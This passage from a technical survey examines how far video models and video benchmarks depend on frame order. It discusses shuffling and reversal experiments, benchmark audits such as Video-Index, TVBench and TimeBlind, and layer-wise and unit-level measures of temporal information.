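| Temporal attentive | 60.8% | 60.8% | 15.7% |

Shuffling changed both scores by 0.00 points, while freezing lowered them to chance or below. The probes needed several frames but apparently not their order. This is plausible for some scenes. If an object changes shape behind a screen, the clip contains both shapes in any frame order. The same can be true of questions about speed.

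The exact zero means only that the attentive probe got 31 of the 51 test scenes right both times, not necessarily the same 31. A test this small could easily miss a real effect of a few points, and these controls used a single random seed. A third probe on the same model, a small multilayer network, lost 9.8 points from shuffling, or five scenes.

V-JEPA 2.1 does not ignore order on every benchmark. Its attentive probe lost 13.8 points from shuffling on MVP, a benchmark of nearly identical video pairs with opposite answers. On IntPhys2, other models with the same kind of probe lost 16 to 27 points from shuffling. V-JEPA 2, for example, fell from 78.4% to 54.9%, below the 60.8% that V-JEPA 2.1 scored on shuffled clips. Since the shuffled frames contain enough information to score at least 60.8%, some of V-JEPA 2's loss may come from shuffling disrupting the model rather than from the loss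 of order information.

### Reversal and the meaning of a drop

Reversing the frames helps distinguish a model that uses their order from one that is merely disrupted by strange input. A model that uses frame order to classify the door clips perfectly would score 50% when the frames are shuffled, but 0% when they are reversed if the experimenter keeps the original labels, because every "opening" becomes a "closing" and vice versa. A model that is merely confused by the altered clips would not be expected to score below chance.

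*From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) finds this pattern in three video models trained to judge whether a claim fits a video. It measures their performance by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. For claims about the order of events, shuffling the video moved the trained judges' AUC towards 50%, and reversing it pushed their AUC below 50%. Judgements about whether an event happened at all, which should depend less on order, changed less.

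A better test is whether the model gives the answer that fits the reversed clip. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, reversed clips from Something-Something, where many actions have an opposite, such as pushing and pulling. V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite action. Their score for how consistently they switched was 2.4 times that of VideoMAEv2 and 9 times that of VideoPrism.

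Reversal is also a limited test, because many questions have no opposite answer and some actions, such as clapping, look much the same backwards. A model may also detect the reversed order and still answer according to what usually happens. When Rahman showed seven models reversed clips as if they were normal videos, six had a measurable bias of this kind. Between 59% and 75% of their errors matched the correct answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37% expected from random errors. A model's failure to switch its answer therefore doesn't show that it can't detect order, since the answer may reflect what usually happens in the world.

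### Reading the result

The same result can have several causes, and most of them need a further test:

| Effect of shuffling | Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds | The task does not need order | See whether accuracy on shuffled clips is high, for this model or for one trained on them |
| Accuracy holds | The model cannot use order | See whether it does better than guessing on ordered clips when the question requires order |
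| Accuracy holds | Another cue is enough for the model | Remove that cue, as silhouettes remove the jersey |
| Accuracy drops | The model uses order | Reverse the clips and see whether its answers switch |
| Accuracy drops | Unfamiliar input disrupts the model | Retrain on shuffled clips and see how much accuracy returns |

A study of emotion recognition shows what can go wrong when only one of these readings gets attention. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, shuffled videos of facial expressions for eight vision-language models and two specialised classifiers. They used 495 clips showing 11 emotions and 700 clips showing 7. The scores are F1, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many cases it finds, averaged over the emotions and shown here out of 100:

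| Model | 11 emotions, ordered | 11 emotions, shuffled | 7 emotions, ordered | 7 emotions, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 36.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 39.9 | 33.5 | 57.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.6 | 36.3 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 27.4 | 26.2 | 55.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.5 | 25.1 | 45.5 | 45.3 |

The specialised classifiers' scores fell by about 15%, while the vision-language models' scores barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues call the Qwen results "definitive evidence" that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames, and they attribute this to the architecture.

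Shuffling the input lowered 14 of the 16 scores for vision-language models, by at most 2.6 points. Each drop is too small to mean much in a test of this size, and the 16 scores are not independent because the models saw the same videos. But with so many drops in the same direction, the scores are poor evidence that the models ignore order completely.

The clips may also have given these models little useful information about order. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the most telling expressions can last a quarter to half a second, and that sparse sampling, such as one frame per second, misses many of them. The order of the remaining frames may then provide little information about the emotion, and a visible smile is good evidence of happiness wherever it comes in the clip. The specialised classifiers' results suggest that order can help with this task. However, these classifiers had been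 fine-tuned on ordered videos of expressions, so part of their performance loss may come from the disruption of unfamiliar input.

The general claim also has a direct counterexample in Qwen3-VL, one of the models in the emotion study. When Rahman shuffled the frames, it lost 30 points on TempCompass's questions about order and 37 points on questions about how something changes, but 1 point on questions about which action a clip shows. A model that processed frames as an unordered bag would give the same answer to every shuffled version of a clip, on any task.

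## How much do today's video benchmark scores depend on order?

On most current video benchmarks, a model can lose the order of the frames and keep nearly all of its score. The broadest evidence comes from Video-Index, the audit of 115 multiple-choice benchmarks that Song and colleagues published in October 2026. They drew up to 300 questions from each benchmark and gave them to Gemini 3.5 Flash, normally with 32 frames of the video. Its accuracy is the reference score. Other readers, which they call attackers, then answered the same questions with less than the full video:

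| Level | What the attackers get | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options, without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or frames from one tenth of the video | 15 |
| No level | – | 38 |

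The exploitability of a benchmark is the largest margin over random guessing that any attacker reaches:

ε = max acc(a) − c

Here acc(a) is the accuracy of attacker a, c is the accuracy of guessing, and s\* is the reference score of the model that has the video. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where ε ≥ s\* − c − δ, with the tolerance δ set to 5 points. Since c appears on both sides, it cancels, so a benchmark breaks at the first level where some attacker gets within 5 points of s\*.

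By this rule, 35 benchmarks break even when attackers are given no frames, and 38 survive every level. The number of survivors rises to 45 with a tolerance of 3 points and falls to 19 with a tolerance of 8 points. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference model instead of Gemini, 48 survive.

A benchmark can break without having a shortcut. If the reference model does no better than guessing, an attacker that also guesses will come within 5 points of it. This seems to be what happened with LongTimeScope, a long-video benchmark that breaks when the attacker sees only the answer options. Guessing gets about 17% of its questions right, and Gemini got 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. Claude Opus 5 reached 45% with up to 600 frames, so the video does help a model that can take in enough of it.

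The captions used at the frame level describe 32 frames, each from a different moment, so a benchmark where they nearly match the reference score may still require several snapshots. Captions came within 5 points of the reference on 23 of 78 benchmarks, compared with 8 for a single frame.

### What shuffling does across the benchmarks

After the first four levels, 53 benchmarks remain unbroken, and Song and colleagues ran both order-level attacks on 51 of them. When the frames were shuffled, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy. With frames from only one tenth of the video, they kept 78%, so missing most of the video usually lowers accuracy much more than seeing it in the wrong order. Benchmarks that a model can answer from text have already dropped out, so they can't explain the high median.

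Individual benchmarks differ widely. These are some of the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with 32 ordered frames | Share of accuracy kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 63% | 48% |
| VSI-Bench | 61% | 54% |
| TimeBlind | 71% | 61% |
| Vinoground | 82% | 66% |
| MVBench | 69% | 75% |
| TemporalBench | 77% | 98% |
| Video-MME | 70% | 105% |

Twelve benchmarks in the full list kept less than three quarters of their accuracy. One of them, VSI-Bench, is about spatial layout, not time. Shuffling may lower accuracy there because it breaks up the camera's path through a room.

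The ratio for a single benchmark is less trustworthy than the median. Song and colleagues compute each ratio only on questions that both runs include, and some benchmarks must have few of these. For example, the humour benchmark v-HUB has a ratio of 215%, which would mean an impossible accuracy of 138% if it applied to the whole sample.

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the benchmarks are meant to test. Song and colleagues class 18 of the 115 as mainly temporal, and none of these breaks at the order level. Six break on their answer options, one on the pool of other questions and one at the frame level, while the other ten survive. The 15 benchmarks that do break at the order level all belong to other groups, which aren't meant to test order. When Song and colleagues counted only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark is meant to test, the number of survivors rose from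 38 to 53.

They also looked at 15 benchmarks whose creators say they test temporal reasoning. Six of the 15 kept over 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. But only seven had withstood the simpler attacks, and six of those seven lost at least a quarter of their accuracy under shuffling. Designers of temporal benchmarks therefore have to check the wording of the answer options first. If the options give away the answer, a model can answer a question about order without any frames, and shuffling them won't lower its accuracy.

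### Correcting for chance

Part of any multiple-choice score is luck, which shuffling cannot remove. A retention figure such as 96% counts that luck as if it were ability that survived the shuffle. To correct for it, subtract the accuracy of guessing from both scores before dividing. If a model scores a on ordered frames and keeps a share r of that score, then

share of the margin over chance kept = (r × a − c) / (a − c)

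On a test with four options, c is 25%. If a model scores 60% and keeps 96% of that score on shuffled frames, it gets 57.6%. Its margin over chance shrinks from 35 points to 32.6, so it keeps 93% of the margin. A model that scores 35% and also keeps 96% of its score drops to 33.6%. Its margin shrinks from 10 points to 8.6, so it keeps only 86% of the margin.

The distortion is worse when questions have only two options. If shuffling destroys everything useful in the video, a model that scored 60% before shuffling will still get about 50% by guessing, so its retention will be about 83%.

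This matters for a result from Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*. They shuffled the input to two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model, on eight established benchmarks. Both versions kept more than 82% of their accuracy on every one, and Ahn and colleagues report no significant difference between ordered and shuffled video on any of them. For the smaller version the raw figures range from 84% on TVBench to 104% on LongVideoBench. The correction changes how the lowest figure looks:

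| Model and test | Ordered | Shuffled | Chance | Accuracy kept | Margin over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MVBench | 56.7% | 55.9% | 27.3% | 99% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, TVBench | 45.3% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-5, TimeBlind | 77.3% | 49.6% | 50.0% | 64% | 0% |

On TVBench the model lost most of its above-chance score. GPT-5 lost all of its above-chance score on TimeBlind, even though it retained 64% of its total score. In the Video-Index audit, Gemini retained 48% of its 63% score on TVBench, or about 30%. This is slightly below chance, so it is also consistent with losing everything above chance.

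The audit's main finding still holds after the correction. Correcting the median itself would require going back to each benchmark, because benchmarks differ in their scores and number of options. But on a four-option benchmark where a model scores between 60% and 70%, a model that retains 96% of its score still keeps 93% or 94% of its margin over chance.

### Sorting the questions one by one

A benchmark's overall score can hide a minority of questions that depend on frame order. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, tried to find these questions with VBenchComp, a procedure that sorts questions by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer them. A question is "LLM-Answerable" if both models are right without the video. It is "Semantic" if both are right with ordered frames and again after each of two shuffles, and "Temporal" if at least one model is right with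 ordered frames and wrong after shuffling. All other questions go into "Others".

Across seven benchmarks, the Temporal share ranged from 9% for NExT-QA to 23% for LVBench. For Video-MME it was 14%.

These shares may overstate how many questions need order, because lucky guesses could account for a large part of them. If two models guessed at random and independently among four options each time, at least one would be right on the ordered frames and wrong on one shuffled version for 1 − (13/16)², or about 34%, of the questions. Temporal questions actually make up between 24% and 42% of those left after removing the LLM-Answerable and Semantic questions, which is about what guessing would produce. Real models don't guess this way on every question, so the comparison doesn't rule out that some Temporal questions need order. Repeated runs on ordered frames would be needed to distinguish those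 questions from lucky guesses.

The category can also leave out questions that need order, because any that are too hard for both models end up in Others, which makes up 47% of LVBench.

The breakdown still helps show where a lead comes from. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%. Qwen2-VL-7B's advantage was largest on the questions that need no video. It trailed on the Temporal questions, 37.8% to 46.7%, but there were only 45 of them, so the gap is four answers.

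In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) ran six tests on 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. Three tests replaced the video with nothing, a transcript of its sound, or captions. The other three used the middle frame, shuffled frames, or an image model that matches separate frames to the question. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, they counted a question as solvable by a shortcut only if all three models in a test got it right. By that criterion, they report that 54% of the questions are solvable without visual input or temporal context.

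The agreement rule, which requires all three models to answer correctly in the same test, makes a large difference. If one correct answer from any model in any of the six tests had been enough, an average of 92.7% of questions would have counted as shortcuts. That figure means little, because 18 random guesses would almost always include a correct one. Under the agreement rule, random guessing would make only about 9% of questions count as shortcuts.

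Lim and colleagues also had people check the 1,758 questions that the shuffling test had flagged and the other five tests had not. People judged that 804 of these (46%) did require the order of events, so Lim and colleagues put them back. Yet three models had each answered all 804 correctly from shuffled frames. The models may have been lucky, or they may have worked out the likely order from what the frames showed.

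After the filtering, 11,332 questions remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 46.7% of them correctly and GPT-4o 27.5%, while guessing would get about 26%. Lim and colleagues conclude that current models barely exceed guessing on questions that truly need video. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter also lowered scores by removing many of the questions that models find easy.

The remaining questions do not isolate order either, because a large part of their difficulty is finding the right moment in the video. For some of them, Lim and colleagues had the exact part of the video that contains the answer. When they gave this part to Eagle2.5, an open-weight video model, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8%. On questions that the filter had rejected, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 80.8%.

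### Order that a model can guess

Everyday events tend to follow a usual order, so someone who sees unordered pictures of stones in a circle, a lighter and a pile of ash can put them in sequence without having watched the fire. Because the bag already reveals much of the order, even a question explicitly about sequence may add little to the order term.

Ahn and colleagues tested how much models rely on the usual order of events. They showed three commercial models videos with three to six events each, gave them descriptions of the events in jumbled order, and asked for the right sequence. They then repeated the test with the events in the videos rearranged. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o got the whole sequence right for 40.8% of the original videos but only 2.1% of the rearranged ones. In 80% of the cases where rearrangement turned a right answer into a wrong one, it gave the same sequence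 both times, following the usual order of events rather than the order on the screen.

The natural conclusion would be that GPT-4o couldn't read the order of events at all, but the second half of the study rules that out. Ahn and colleagues built a benchmark called VECTOR by joining unrelated clips of human actions, so that one event gives no hint about the next. In its basic task, a model has to list the events in order, choosing from 20 possible actions:

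| Model | Four events, all in the right order | Eight events, all in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.0% | 0.3% |

A model that recognised all four events and guessed their order would be right 1 time in 24, or 4%. GPT-4o therefore read the order in most of these videos. It could use order when nothing else was available, and mostly failed to when a familiar script suggested a different answer. (The two tasks also differ in other ways. The descriptions in the first are longer and the events are harder to tell apart, which may be why GPT-4o did worse there even on the original videos.)

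LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, named about 80% of the actions that occurred when there were eight events, but it captured little of their order and almost never got the full sequence right.

### Tests built to need time

If most benchmarks don't require order, a better test would use questions that can't be answered without it. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) designed *TVBench* to replace MVBench, where they had found many wrong options easy to dismiss. When a video moves from one scene to another, an MVBench question might include a wrong option naming a place that never appears. The options in TVBench name the two scenes that do appear, in either order. When a question asks which action came first, both options are actions from the video. Cores and colleagues wrote the questions from fixed templates and balanced the answers so that neither the wording nor the most common answer would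 help a model guess.

TVBench has 2,654 questions in ten tasks, and guessing would score 33.3%. Tests on models from 2024, which are now long out of date, show that the design worked. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a single random frame, scored 21.2 points above chance on MVBench but only 3.0 points above chance on TVBench. Tarsier-34B, one of the better video models at the time, was tested on videos with their frames shuffled and scored 33.9 points above chance on MVBench and 4.7 points above chance on TVBench.

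Tarsier's score fell to 4.9 points below chance when the TVBench videos were reversed, the clearest sign that it used order. The score didn't fall further partly because some tasks, such as counting repeated actions, have no opposite answer.

Many well-known models of 2024, including GPT-4o and several open-weight video models, scored near chance on the test even with the frames in order. The best model scored 22.2 points above chance. Shuffling could hardly lower the scores of the models near chance, as with VIOLET on its before-or-after questions.

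*TimeBlind* (2026) controls static cues more tightly by using minimal pairs. Each of its 600 items has two short videos that show nearly the same people, objects and background but differ in what happens. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each differs between the videos. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends such pairs because they prevent models from answering based on appearance alone.

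The strict score counts an item only if the model gets all four combinations of video and question right. Independent guessing would achieve this 1 time in 16, or 6.3%. The results for GPT-5 and for people were:

| Input | Single answers right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5, ordered frames | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| People, normal video | 99.3% | 98.2% |

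The strict score of 3.0% is below chance because the model tends to give the same answer for both videos, which also explains GPT-4o's below-chance blind score on Vinoground.

TimeBlind concludes that its questions require the temporal sequence. This is surely right for many of them, but the cup question is a counterexample. Frames of a shaken cup show it in several positions, whatever their order, while frames of a still cup all look alike, so a perfect model could answer from unordered frames. GPT-5's fall to chance shows only that GPT-5 needed ordered frames. Retraining an open-weight model on shuffled clips would help show whether the questions themselves require order.

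GPT-5's failures with ordered frames also have more than one cause. The main test used one frame per second, and the videos last 8.5 seconds on average, so a model often had to judge a movement from eight or nine frames. At five frames per second, GPT-5's strict score rose from 46.3% to 51.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 48.2% to 56.2%. Both scores dropped at ten frames per second. GPT-5 got 58.3% of items about which event happened, but only 32.4% of those about how it happened, such as its speed or force. Sparse sampling plausibly explains some of the gap between those two scores, but it can't explain most of the gap between the model and humans.

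### The same models on both kinds of test

The results of the audits and the purpose-built tests are compatible, even though shuffling hardly affects scores in the audits and sharply lowers them in the purpose-built tests. The easiest way to see this is to follow one model through both.

In the Video-Index audit, shuffling the frames did not lower Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on Video-MME, but it reduced the model's TVBench score to about chance. With shuffled frames, LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 97% of its margin over chance on MVBench and 38% on TVBench. Each model was the same on both benchmarks, so the small effect of shuffling on Video-MME and MVBench is mainly due to their questions. It does not support the claim that video models in general ignore order.

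These models don't necessarily use order whenever they see a video. Gemini's results on TVBench show that it can use order when a question can't be answered without it, but its Video-MME scores don't show whether it does so there. GPT-4o identified the order of unrelated clips quite well but ignored the order of everyday events that had been rearranged.

Averages within a benchmark cause the same confusion. LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 86% of its TempCompass score when the video frames were shuffled, but that score combines questions about order with questions about which action a clip shows. In other models, Rahman found that shuffling caused very different losses on the two types of question.

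Newer models do much better on questions that resist the known shortcuts. Song and colleagues selected 840 of the hardest questions from their pool, 210 of them temporal, and gave them to AI agents that could extract frames, crop them and jump to a chosen time. On the temporal questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.7%, compared with 68.0% for human volunteers. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.2% with the tools and 56.2% with a fixed set of frames instead.

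Nine open-weight models scored between 10.0% and 21.0% on the same questions. These scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. Song and colleagues screened the pool with two small open-weight models and discarded every question that the smaller one could answer from 32 frames in the normal order, so models with similar abilities were bound to do badly on the rest. They did not use the commercial agents in that screening, although they did use Claude Opus 5 as an attacker and to check the answers.

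These scores show that the best agents can answer temporal questions on which the tested shortcuts mostly fail. They don't show how much the agents relied on order, because Song and colleagues did not repeat the agent runs on shuffled videos. Shuffling would also be harder for an agent than for a model with a fixed input, because an agent that fetches frames by their timestamps could sort them back into order. The experimenter would have to rearrange the stored video and remove every trace of the original times.

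## How is dynamic information inside a model measured?

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. Suppose a model gives "opening" a probability of 90% when a door clip runs forwards and 60% when it runs backwards. Reversing the clip lowers the model's confidence, but its top answer is still "opening", so its accuracy against the original labels doesn't change.

A model can also work out the order of events partway through its computation and then lose it. *Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a yes-or-no question whose right answer changes when the video runs backwards. The paper uses the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers, to find which answer scores higher at each layer. With the forward video, the right answer scored higher at every layer. With the reversed video, it moved ahead in the middle layers but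 fell behind in later ones, and the model gave the same answer for both videos. This is one hand-picked case, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

### Static and dynamic units

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) sort the parts of a network by the kind of information they respond to. They use two kinds of clip pair. A dynamic pair shows the same video in two artistic styles, so the colours and textures differ but the movement is the same. A static pair keeps the style and shuffles the frames, so the pictures match but the movement doesn't.

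Both clips of a pair go through the trained network. Each unit (one channel of a layer) produces many values for a clip, and their average gives one number. Kowal and colleagues then correlate a unit's numbers for the first clips with its numbers for the second clips, across all pairs of one kind:

s(i) = Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var z₁(i) × Var z₂(i))

Here z₁(i) and z₂(i) are the numbers that unit i gives for the two clips of a pair. A unit that responds to green lawns should give similar numbers before and after a shuffle, but different ones when the lawn changes colour. A threshold of 0.5 puts each unit into one of four classes, as in these invented examples:

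| Correlation on static pairs | Correlation on dynamic pairs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Static |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Dynamic |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Joint |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Residual |

For a whole layer, they average the correlations over its units to get S(static) and S(dynamic), and add a reference value S(identical) = 1 for pairs of identical clips. The static share is then

exp(S(static)) / [exp(S(static)) + exp(S(dynamic)) + exp(S(identical))]

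and the dynamic share has exp(S(dynamic)) on top instead. Kowal and colleagues treat these shares as the proportion of units that encode each factor, but the formula doesn't count units. With average correlations of 0.95 and 0.37, a layer gets a static share of 38% and a dynamic share of 21%. A layer with no correlation of either kind would also get a dynamic share of 21%. The shares are useful for comparing networks, but they mean little on their own.

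Almost every network trained on Kinetics encoded far more static than dynamic information in its last layer. These included the transformers MViT and TimeSformer, and networks with filters that span several frames, such as I3D. Most of the networks with such filters encoded about as much dynamic information as C2D, which applies its filters to each frame separately.

The main exception was SlowFast, which has a slow branch for a few widely spaced frames and a fast branch for many closely spaced ones. The fast branch had many purely dynamic units, and its connections to the slow branch raised the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 points.

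The same group extended the study in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022). In VisTR, a transformer that outlines and tracks objects, they found only static and joint units. They also revised some of the results on training data. The table shows the revised shares for SlowFast's two branches, each trained as a separate network:

| Training data | Slow branch, static | Slow branch, dynamic | Fast branch, static | Fast branch, dynamic |
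|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 32.6% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 28.5% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Kinetics | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |

Diving48 was designed to rule out static cues, so all its classes are dives, some of which differ by a single rotation or flip. Networks trained on it still encoded more static than dynamic information. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Something-Something is the better test of dynamics. The slow branch's results barely support this, because its dynamic share on Something-Something fell from 28.2% to 23.6% in the revised paper and is now almost the same as on Diving48. More convincingly, when they trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, accuracy fell much further on Something-Something than on the other two datasets.

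The names "static" and "joint" don't accurately describe every unit in those classes. Shuffling keeps all of a clip's frames, so a unit that responds only when a clip shows a door both open and closed counts as static, although no single frame shows both. Restyling keeps outlines, so a unit that detects the shape of a dog can correlate strongly on both kinds of pair and count as joint even if it doesn't respond to movement. The extended study acknowledges that shape can't be fully separated from either factor.

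### Changes in the answer probabilities

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, need only a model's answer probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they record the probability pₖ that the model gives to option k on the normal video, and the probability qₖ on the reversed video. Their temporal divergence score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

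TDS = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

If reversal has no effect, the score is zero. For the model whose confidence in "opening" falls from 90% to 60%, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If its confidence fell to 10% instead, the score would be 1.76.

Xue and colleagues used the score to find out which benchmarks depend on the direction of time. They chose three of eight models for combining high accuracy on TVBench with a large drop when its videos were played backwards. Before scoring, they discarded questions that these three models answered better, on average, with the video reversed. Of the eight benchmarks they compared, TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass scored highest, while VITATECS, TemporalBench and NExT-QA were among the lowest. TVBench's high score is partly a result of the method, since the models were chosen for how they performed on it. But the Video-Index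 audit found a similar contrast using a different model and shuffling instead of reversal. Shuffling lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by about half on TVBench and barely changed it on TemporalBench.

Because each question gets its own score, Xue and colleagues could also pick out the most sensitive ones. They collected 1,800 of them for a new benchmark, AoTBench, leaving out those that all three models got right. (They also turned reversal into a training reward.)

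The score measures how much the probabilities moved, but not whether they moved towards the answer that fits the reversed video. It also depends on confidence, so a model that switches from 99% to 1% scores 4.50, while one that switches from 90% to 10% scores 1.76, though both have changed their answer. A few very confident switches can therefore dominate a benchmark's average.

Low scores, like small shuffling effects, are ambiguous. One part of AoTBench tests whether a model can tell if a video is playing forwards or backwards. Nearly all the open-weight models gave the same answer to every video, and so scored 50.0% on one set of clips and 51.6% on another. Their accuracy and final answers can't show whether they had encoded the direction at an earlier stage.

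### Divergence from layer to layer

Shin and colleagues look for that earlier stage. At each layer, they take the vector at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. They do this once with the forward video and once with the reversed one, and compute

divergence = ‖h(forward) − h(reversed)‖ / ‖h(forward)‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of a vector. If the forward vector is (3, 4) and the reversed one is (3, 3), they differ by 1, the forward vector has length 5, and the divergence is 0.2.

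In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, the divergence started low, rose sharply to a peak in the mid-to-late layers and then declined. The measurements used 50 pairs of videos from TempCompass, with questions whose answers change when the video is reversed. The peak in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at layer 20 of 28.

This peak shrank considerably when Shin and colleagues showed the same video pairs but asked whether the video was filmed indoors, or whether a week has seven days. The last position therefore gathers information about order mainly when answering the question requires it.

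They also blocked the last position from reading the rest of the input, a few layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell most when the blocked layers were near the peak. This shows that the layers around the peak matter for answering, but the block cuts off the question and the frames' content as well as their order.

The decline after the peak is harder to interpret because vectors grow longer in later layers, and the formula divides by that length. If the two vectors in the example became (30, 40) and (30, 38), their difference would have doubled, but the divergence would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.04. So divergence may fall because other information has grown, even if no information about order has been lost. Relative size does matter, because a transformer rescales the vectors at each layer, but a small difference can still decide a yes-or-no answer if it lies in the right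 direction.

The position of the peak also varies. In Gemma4-12B, which Shin and colleagues tested later, the peak came at layer 46 of 48, so there were almost no later layers in which fading could occur.

Their remedy takes the difference between the forward and reversed vectors at the peak and adds it back in later layers, which raised accuracy on TempCompass by 0.9 to 2.7 points in the three main models. They also tried subtracting the difference instead, and this is the more informative test. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

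| Type of question | Divergence at the peak | Difference added | Difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How something changes | 0.169 | +6.6 | −36.3 |
| Order of events | 0.138 | +3.9 | −27.4 |
| Direction | 0.074 | +2.3 | −12.6 |
| Action | 0.059 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Speed | 0.057 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Subtracting the difference made performance much worse on questions whose answer depends on the direction of time, and had almost no effect on the others. The difference must therefore carry information that later layers can use to answer. It is less certain how much those layers normally rely on this information, because subtracting the difference also moves the model's representation towards the one it forms for the reversed video.

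### From "pushing" to "pulling"

A change in a representation may be mere disruption. To see whether it makes sense, Alrasheed and colleagues check where the model's answer goes. Their semantic flip rate, r, covers only the clips whose predicted action changes under reversal. It is the share of those changes that end on the opposite action, such as "pulling" after "pushing". They combine it with the cosine similarity between the representations of the forward and reversed clips, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction:

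directional coherence score = r × (1 − cosine)

If 77.1% of a model's changes go to the opposite action and the cosine is 0.366, the score is 0.771 × 0.634, or 0.489.

Those figures are for V-JEPA 2 on a set of first-person kitchen videos, which Alrasheed and colleagues added in September 2026 to a comparison they first published in May. The comparison covers four main encoders, networks that turn a video into a representation, each with about 300 million parameters. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 by filling in missing pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos with text. Alrasheed and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained the same small classifier on each one. They used V-JEPA 1, an older model, as a control for the amount of training data.

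The last column below comes from a separate test in which a simple classifier had to distinguish opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Flip rate | Cosine | Coherence score | Opposites told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 1 | 0.798 | 0.367 | 0.505 | 67.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.771 | 0.366 | 0.489 | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.811 | 0.482 | 0.420 | 63.1% |
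| VideoMAEv2 | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.265 | 56.8% |
| VideoPrism | 0.425 | 0.851 | 0.063 | 60.7% |

The V-JEPA models lead on every measure here, and the models rank in nearly the same order by cosine on Something-Something. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the lead to the training objective, though they acknowledge that the encoders also differ in kind of training data and training schedule. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the lead, since V-JEPA 2 trained on about eleven times as many clips as V-JEPA 1, yet their cosines are almost equal.

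The size of the lead is less reliable than its direction, because the flip rate doesn't measure how often a model changes its prediction and partly reflects general skill. An encoder that often misidentifies the action is unlikely to lead to the correct opposite. On the kitchen videos, accuracy was 41.5% with VideoPrism and 81.5% with V-JEPA 2.1.

The cosine has a bigger problem. VideoPrism's representations stay similar whatever happens to the clip. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half of the small blocks that make up a clip, its cosine stayed above 0.98 on Something-Something while its accuracy collapsed to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's representations moved further, but it kept 46.1% accuracy. Even pure noise in place of the clip left VideoPrism's cosine above 0.77. So its cosine of 0.851 under reversal doesn't show that it ignores direction, and in the last column it beats VideoMAEv2,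 whose coherence score is four times as high. (That column isn't free of static cues either, since an open fridge looks different from a closed one.)

### Shuffling, freezing and planning

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the four main encoders on shuffled and frozen clips from Something-Something. All four kept moderate accuracy when whole segments of a clip changed places, yet this reordering accounted for most of the change that a full shuffle caused in their representations. A representation can therefore change a lot while many answers stay correct.

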